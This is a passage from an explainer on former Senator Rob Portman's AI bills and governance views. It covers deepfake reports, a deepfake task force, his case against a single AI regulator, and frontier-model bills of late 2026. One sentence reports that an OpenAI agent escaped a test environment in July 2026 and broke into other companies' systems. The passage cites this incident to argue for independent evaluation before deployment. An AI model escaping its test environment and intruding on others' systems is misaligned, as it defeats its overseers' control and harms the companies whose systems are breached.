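5. NIST would set up a way to accredit organizations to review AI used by the military, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and the FBI. The reviewers would look for effects on Americans' privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

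The first part became law, at least for the Defense Department, through the NDAA for fiscal year 2022. The fifth does not appear to have become law in any form, which is a loss. Reviewers checked by NIST would have examined the AI systems, so agencies would not have been the only judges of their own tools. An accredited reviewer could also have looked at some of the military and intelligence systems missing from the public lists of AI uses.

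The fourth part repeated the senators' request, made in a letter to NSF earlier in 2021, for separate institutes to study AI safety and ethics. They defined AI safety as technical work to make AI systems less dangerous, and AI ethics as quantitative analysis of problems such as unfairness and discrimination. NSF already included both in its other AI research, but the senators wanted researchers to study them "for their own ends", as they wrote in the letter, which Senator Martin Heinrich's office released.

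This was a good argument, because a team building AI for farming will usually study safety only as far as farming requires, and may never get to problems that all AI systems share. In May 2023 NSF announced an institute for trustworthy AI led by the University of Maryland, which is close to what the senators had asked for. It is hard to credit the letter for this, though, because the 2020 law had already named trustworthiness as a suitable subject for an institute.

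### Annual reports on deepfakes

Portman also introduced the bipartisan Deepfake Report Act in July 2019. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote 15 days later. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost less than $500,000 through 2024, according to the committee's *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (2019). The full Senate passed it in October without objection or a recorded vote, according to the Congressional Record's *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (2019). It became law more than a year later as section 9004 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021.

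Portman's bills call deepfakes "digital content forgeries", meaning audio, visual or text content that someone makes or alters with AI or similar technology in order to mislead. The text of the law, in AGORA's *Department of Homeland Security reports on digital content forgery technology* (2021), tells the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to report to Congress each year on:

- how people make and spread forgeries, and how the technology is changing;
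- the types of forgery, including those used for fraud, harassment or silencing vulnerable people;
- how foreign governments, and private groups in the United States, use or could use them;
- the dangers and benefits of the technology;
- ways to detect forgeries and warn people about them;
- other technical countermeasures.

Congress had ordered a narrower deepfake report the year before, according to Security Management's *U.S. Laws Address Deepfakes*, and another law of December 2020 ordered NSF to research deepfakes and NIST to support standards. Portman's law doesn't restrict anyone, whereas by then Texas had banned deepfakes meant to influence elections and Virginia had banned deepfake pornography.

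The public cannot easily tell how well DHS has done the job, because DHS only has to send its reports to Congress. The reports must be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex. The purpose clause of the 2019 bill had called for DHS to "publish" an annual report, but the final text does not require this. If no public copy exists for a given year, that is therefore not evidence that DHS skipped the report.

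The number of reports DHS must submit is unclear. The first was due by January 1, 2022, with more due "annually thereafter for 5 years". The Congressional Budget Office read similar wording in the 2019 bill as requiring five reports in total, which would put the last deadline at the start of 2026. A more literal reading is one report plus five more, with the last due by January 1, 2027.

### The deepfake task force

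By 2021 Portman wanted more than reports, and in July he and Peters introduced the Deepfake Task Force Act, which would have brought together 12 experts from government, universities, companies and nonprofits. In HSGAC's *Peters and Portman Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Create Task Force at DHS*, he said that "for most of human history seeing meant believing" and that deepfakes were making this less true.

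The bill covered two approaches, detection and provenance. Detection means examining a file for signs of forgery, such as strange lighting or statistical traces left by an AI model, but forgers can keep improving their tools until the signs disappear. Provenance means keeping a record of where a file came from. A camera can attach a digital signature when it takes a photo, and editing software can add each later change to the record. Anyone with the right software can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has tampered with the signed file.

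The U.S. Senate's *Deepfake Task Force Act* (2021) called for research on both approaches but put more weight on provenance. The task force would have had to study how to tell harmless edits from deceptive ones and how provenance systems would affect privacy. A record that proves who took a photo could help a news agency but endanger a dissident. Provenance also depends on support from many cameras, programs and websites. Most genuine photos have no such record, so a missing record doesn't show that a picture is fake.

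HSGAC approved the bill on August 4, 2021, six days after its introduction, but did not formally send it to the full Senate until May 24, 2022. ProPublica's *Deepfake Task Force Act* (2021) lists no later action, and the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2023. The official record contains no reason. The simplest explanation is that it was never added to a larger bill, the route by which most of Portman's AI bills passed.

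Politics may have made this harder. All five cosponsors were Democrats, a bad sign for a Republican's bill. DHS had also suspended its new Disinformation Governance Board on May 18, 2022, after Republicans attacked it as a threat to free speech. Portman's task force had a different purpose, but few Republicans would have wanted to defend it that summer because DHS would have helped lead it and the bill called for ideas on partnerships to "fight disinformation".

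Other lawmakers have since taken up provenance. In April 2025 Heinrich joined Marsha Blackburn and Maria Cantwell in reintroducing the COPIED Act, which would direct NIST to develop standards for provenance records and would ban people from removing those records in order to deceive. California went further in October 2025 by enacting AB 853. From 2027 the law requires large online platforms to show users the provenance data attached to content, and from 2028 it requires makers of new cameras and phones to offer a way of adding that data. Portman's task force could not have imposed such requirements, but if Congress had passed his bill in 2022, the task force's plan would have been due in 2024, about 22 months after the bill became law.

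## How did Portman think AI should be governed?

Portman wanted the government to regulate AI mainly by its uses, through existing agencies, and to invest in research to keep the United States ahead of China. He opposed a single federal regulator for all AI, but he thought some new rules might be necessary, including for the most advanced systems.

He explained these views in two texts in 2023, after leaving the Senate. He wrote an op-ed in The Hill, *Congress must get ahead on AI legislation before it’s too late*, with Sam Mulopulos, a former aide who had handled the AI Caucus for him, according to the Wilson Center's *Sam Mulopulos*. On December 6, he submitted the *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman* (2023) to one of the AI Insight Forums, which Chuck Schumer organized so that senators could hear from experts.

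### Four proposals for Congress

In the op-ed, Portman and Mulopulos worried that Congress would spend years debating a comprehensive AI law and do nothing in the meantime. They also didn't want it to rush through a law with consequences nobody had foreseen. So they proposed four smaller steps that Congress could take quickly:

1. Make clear that civil rights laws apply to algorithms' decisions just as they apply to people's, and give NIST more money to test AI, including for bias.
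2. Give the Biden administration the money and authority to build the NAIRR.
3. Pass the Deepfake Task Force Act.
4. Create a commission on the future of work, modeled on the NSCAI, to recommend policies that would create jobs and protect workers' dignity.

The first proposal would have affected private companies most directly. Discrimination in hiring or lending is already illegal, but a clear law would make it harder for an employer to blame its software. The money for testing matters too, because even the company that uses an algorithm often has trouble proving that it discriminates.

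The op-ed also helps explain why the deepfake bill died. Portman and Mulopulos wrote that it had "narrowly missed" a place in the previous year's defense bill.

### The AI policy cycle

In a broader statement in December, Portman wrote that Congress had mostly funded research and set rules for the government's own AI while he was co-chair of the caucus. Now it was debating whether to regulate everyone else's. He proposed a framework for that debate, the "AI policy cycle," which consists of promoting innovation, channeling AI into productive uses, and mitigating the harms that come with those uses. Innovation leads to more useful applications, and as people use them more widely, more can go wrong. Under this framework, the government should then reduce the harms without blocking the next round of innovation.

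He thought Congress had neglected the second part. He wanted more AI in manufacturing, logistics, healthcare and national security, but had little interest in its use in social media, arguing that "more targeted cat videos do not enhance societal well-being".

As a healthcare example, Portman wrongly wrote that doctors were using AI to review mammograms 30 times faster and with 99 percent accuracy. He gave no source, but the figures trace back to a study at Houston Methodist Hospital. In *Correlating mammographic and pathologic findings in clinical decision support*, Patel, Puppala and colleagues (2016) used software to extract findings from the text of mammogram and pathology reports for 543 patients. The software did not analyze the images. Yee (2016), in *AI could help reduce unnecessary breast biopsies*, called the study a proof of concept, so it is also poor evidence that doctors were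 using the tool in ordinary practice.

AI that does read the images has since done well in a Swedish trial. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 people, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to a 2026 expert paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. This supports Portman's general point about healthcare, but a 44 percent cut lets radiologists read only about 1.8 times as many scans in the same time, far short of 30 times.

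Portman then applied all three parts of the cycle to national security. To promote innovation, he wanted Congress to establish the NAIRR, so that a good researcher wouldn't have to work for a big technology company to get enough computing power.

The first productive use of AI Portman named was helping to predict when ships, aircraft and vehicles need maintenance, so that they spend less time out of service. AI can also help analysts get through large amounts of intelligence, improve military logistics, spot weak points in supply chains, and find new vulnerabilities in computer networks for both defense and attack.

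To reduce harms, Portman proposed more AI training for service members and their leaders, in addition to the training he had already helped create for officials who buy AI. He also wanted standards for tracing deepfakes and better protection against the theft of American research.

The harms Portman chose, deepfakes and stolen research, are real problems but have little to do with uses such as predicting repairs or analyzing intelligence. He also wrote that AI could make targeting more accurate and reduce civilian casualties, but he did not discuss what should happen when a targeting system makes a mistake. Training was his main safeguard for the military's own AI.

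The cycle also doesn't help much when its parts conflict. A safety test that delays a useful product by six months reduces harm but slows innovation. Portman wanted policymakers to balance the two, but he gave them no way to decide which should take priority.

### Competition with China

Portman's case for research spending relied heavily on China, which he said intended to be the world's dominant AI power by 2030. He noted that China had 515 state key laboratories in 2019. That number is weak evidence about AI because the laboratories cover many fields of science and engineering, but few people doubt that China has invested heavily in AI.

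He also wanted the United States to shape the rules that other countries follow, including technical standards, the shared specifications that let products from different companies work together. Groups tied to China had become active in the international bodies that write these standards, and Portman feared these groups would make AI surveillance seem normal. He had raised a similar concern in March 2020, when he, Mark Warner of Virginia and other senators from both parties wrote to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo. They objected to China's use of AI to oppress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and asked Pompeo to work with allies to stop the technology from spreading.

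Trade agreements are another way to govern AI, and Portman knew them well as a former US Trade Representative. He praised the digital trade rules in the agreement with Mexico and Canada, which protect the flow of data across borders and limit when governments can demand a foreign company's source code. In October 2023 the Biden administration had withdrawn its support for similar rules at the World Trade Organization. Portman thought this gave up American leadership to China. Former trade negotiators in the technology industry also warned of diplomatic harm because the withdrawal put the United States at odds with the European Union, Japan and other allies, according to CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*.

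Katherine Tai, then the trade representative, said the country needed "policy space" to settle its own laws on privacy and other issues first. ITIF's *USTR Tai’s Justification to Take a Time-out on Digital Trade* (2023) disputed this. Tai's argument has some force for AI, because a treaty that limits access to source code could also limit how regulators inspect foreign AI systems. Portman did not address this conflict, which may be small because the agreement with Mexico and Canada lets regulators see code for a specific investigation.

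His last concern was research security. As chairman of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, he had led a two-year inquiry into China's talent recruitment programs. He said that since the late 1990s these programs had recruited scientists in the United States to hand over research funded by American taxpayers. In 2020 he and Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the Safeguarding American Innovation Act. One provision would let the State Department deny visas to people coming to steal emerging technology such as AI. Portman said both the Trump and Biden administrations had asked for this power. The Senate passed the proposal as part of a larger bill on competition with China, but it was not yet law when he wrote.

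The visa provision could backfire if officials used it too broadly. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from China, and turning away honest ones would make it harder to win the competition Portman cared about.

### The case against a single regulator

In 2023 several prominent people wanted the government to license advanced AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May that a new agency should license the most capable models. In September Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent licensing body. Hawley had already called on Congress to "stave off the harms of unchecked AI development" (The Washington Times, 2023), so not all Republicans shared Portman's view.

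Portman's main objection to a "Food and Drug Administration for algorithms" was that AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. He thought such an agency would treat very different products the same way, and would probably regulate too much. Existing agencies also had many powers they could use. The FDA, for example, already reviews AI tools that help diagnose disease. Portman therefore wanted anyone who proposed a new regulator to show first what the existing ones could not do. He also thought Congress should consider whether those agencies just needed more money, expertise or authority.

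This is a good argument against one agency for all AI. People who know medicine will usually judge a cancer detector better than AI generalists, and a bank regulator knows more about loans. The argument is weaker against an agency that oversees only frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems), which is closer to what Altman had in mind.

Portman's own comparisons also support more than one view of how AI should be governed. When he discussed the military's role in developing AI, he compared the technology to the airplane and nuclear power, both of which have their own federal regulators. According to Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, Senator Hickenlooper made a similar comparison in November 2026 to argue that the country should race China but regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes.

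### What he left open

Portman accepted that existing powers might not cover some problems and that Congress might need to act. He suggested, for example, that it could clarify who is legally liable when AI contributes to harm, require companies to label AI tools and services, or create "structures to monitor and manage novel risks from the most advanced AI systems".

The last example is a large exception because it could cover anything from a small monitoring office to a licensing agency. Portman did not say which risks he meant or what the structures should look like. This may be because he was writing for a forum on national security, and Schumer held a separate one on "doomsday scenarios" the same day, according to Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023).

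### Is it enough to regulate each use?

Regulating AI one use at a time makes sense when the harm comes from a particular use. This was true of most AI problems Congress dealt with while Portman was a senator. Bills in his last Congress mostly covered discrimination, privacy, manipulation and similar issues, according to *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (2023), a survey by IDDP, an institute at George Washington University. A biased hiring tool, for example, hurts people when an employer uses it, and the agencies that enforce employment law can act.

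Supporters of frontier oversight think some risks come from the model itself. A single model can write advertisements, fix software and find security holes, and it has all of those abilities before any customer chooses a use for it. If one ability is dangerous, a health or banking regulator may see only a small part of the problem, and nobody is responsible for the whole.

Portman listed finding network vulnerabilities among the productive uses of AI, but the same ability helps criminals and hostile governments. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) described a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after the announcement, especially among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI.

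A model can also cause harm before its release. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited incidents like this in a letter to the Senate. They asked for mandatory, independent evaluations before companies deploy advanced models, even internally.

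Criminal law already covers hacking, as a defender of Portman's approach could point out, but it mostly applies after the damage and doesn't give anyone the job of checking a model beforehand. A stronger defense is that tests of models can't replace rules for their uses, since a model can pass every safety test and still give a hospital bad advice. The government probably needs both kinds of oversight. Portman's demand that people show a gap before creating a regulator is fair, and for the most advanced models that gap is much easier to show now than in 2023.

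### The bills of late 2026

Licensing went out of favor for a while after 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* described federal worries about overregulation and an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, a milder idea than licensing. But by December 2026, members of Congress had proposed much tougher measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

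- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.
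- Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organizations to check models, as the MONITOR Act would, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

All three are narrower than the regulator Portman criticized, because they focus on advanced models and don't cover most other algorithms. They could fit his exception for "the most advanced AI systems", and the SAFE AI Act also addresses his question about liability. The FRONTIER Act is probably the easiest to reconcile with his 2023 statement. The MONITOR Act is harder, because a company would need permission for each release, and Portman worried a lot about slowing innovation. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is even further from his approach. It would ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils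 bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Portman does not seem to have taken a public position on any of these bills, or to have said much about AI since 2023. He is a visiting fellow at the American Enterprise Institute and chairs the Portman Center for Policy Solutions at the University of Cincinnati, according to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Rob Portman*. His center co-hosted a lunch on AI policy in September 2025 whose speakers included Senator Bernie Moreno and Representative Greg Landsman, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Moreno, Landsman discuss AI policy at UC's 1819 Innovation Hub* (2025), but this is little evidence of what he thinks now. His known views on regulation date from 2023, well before Mythos and the incidents of summer 2026.
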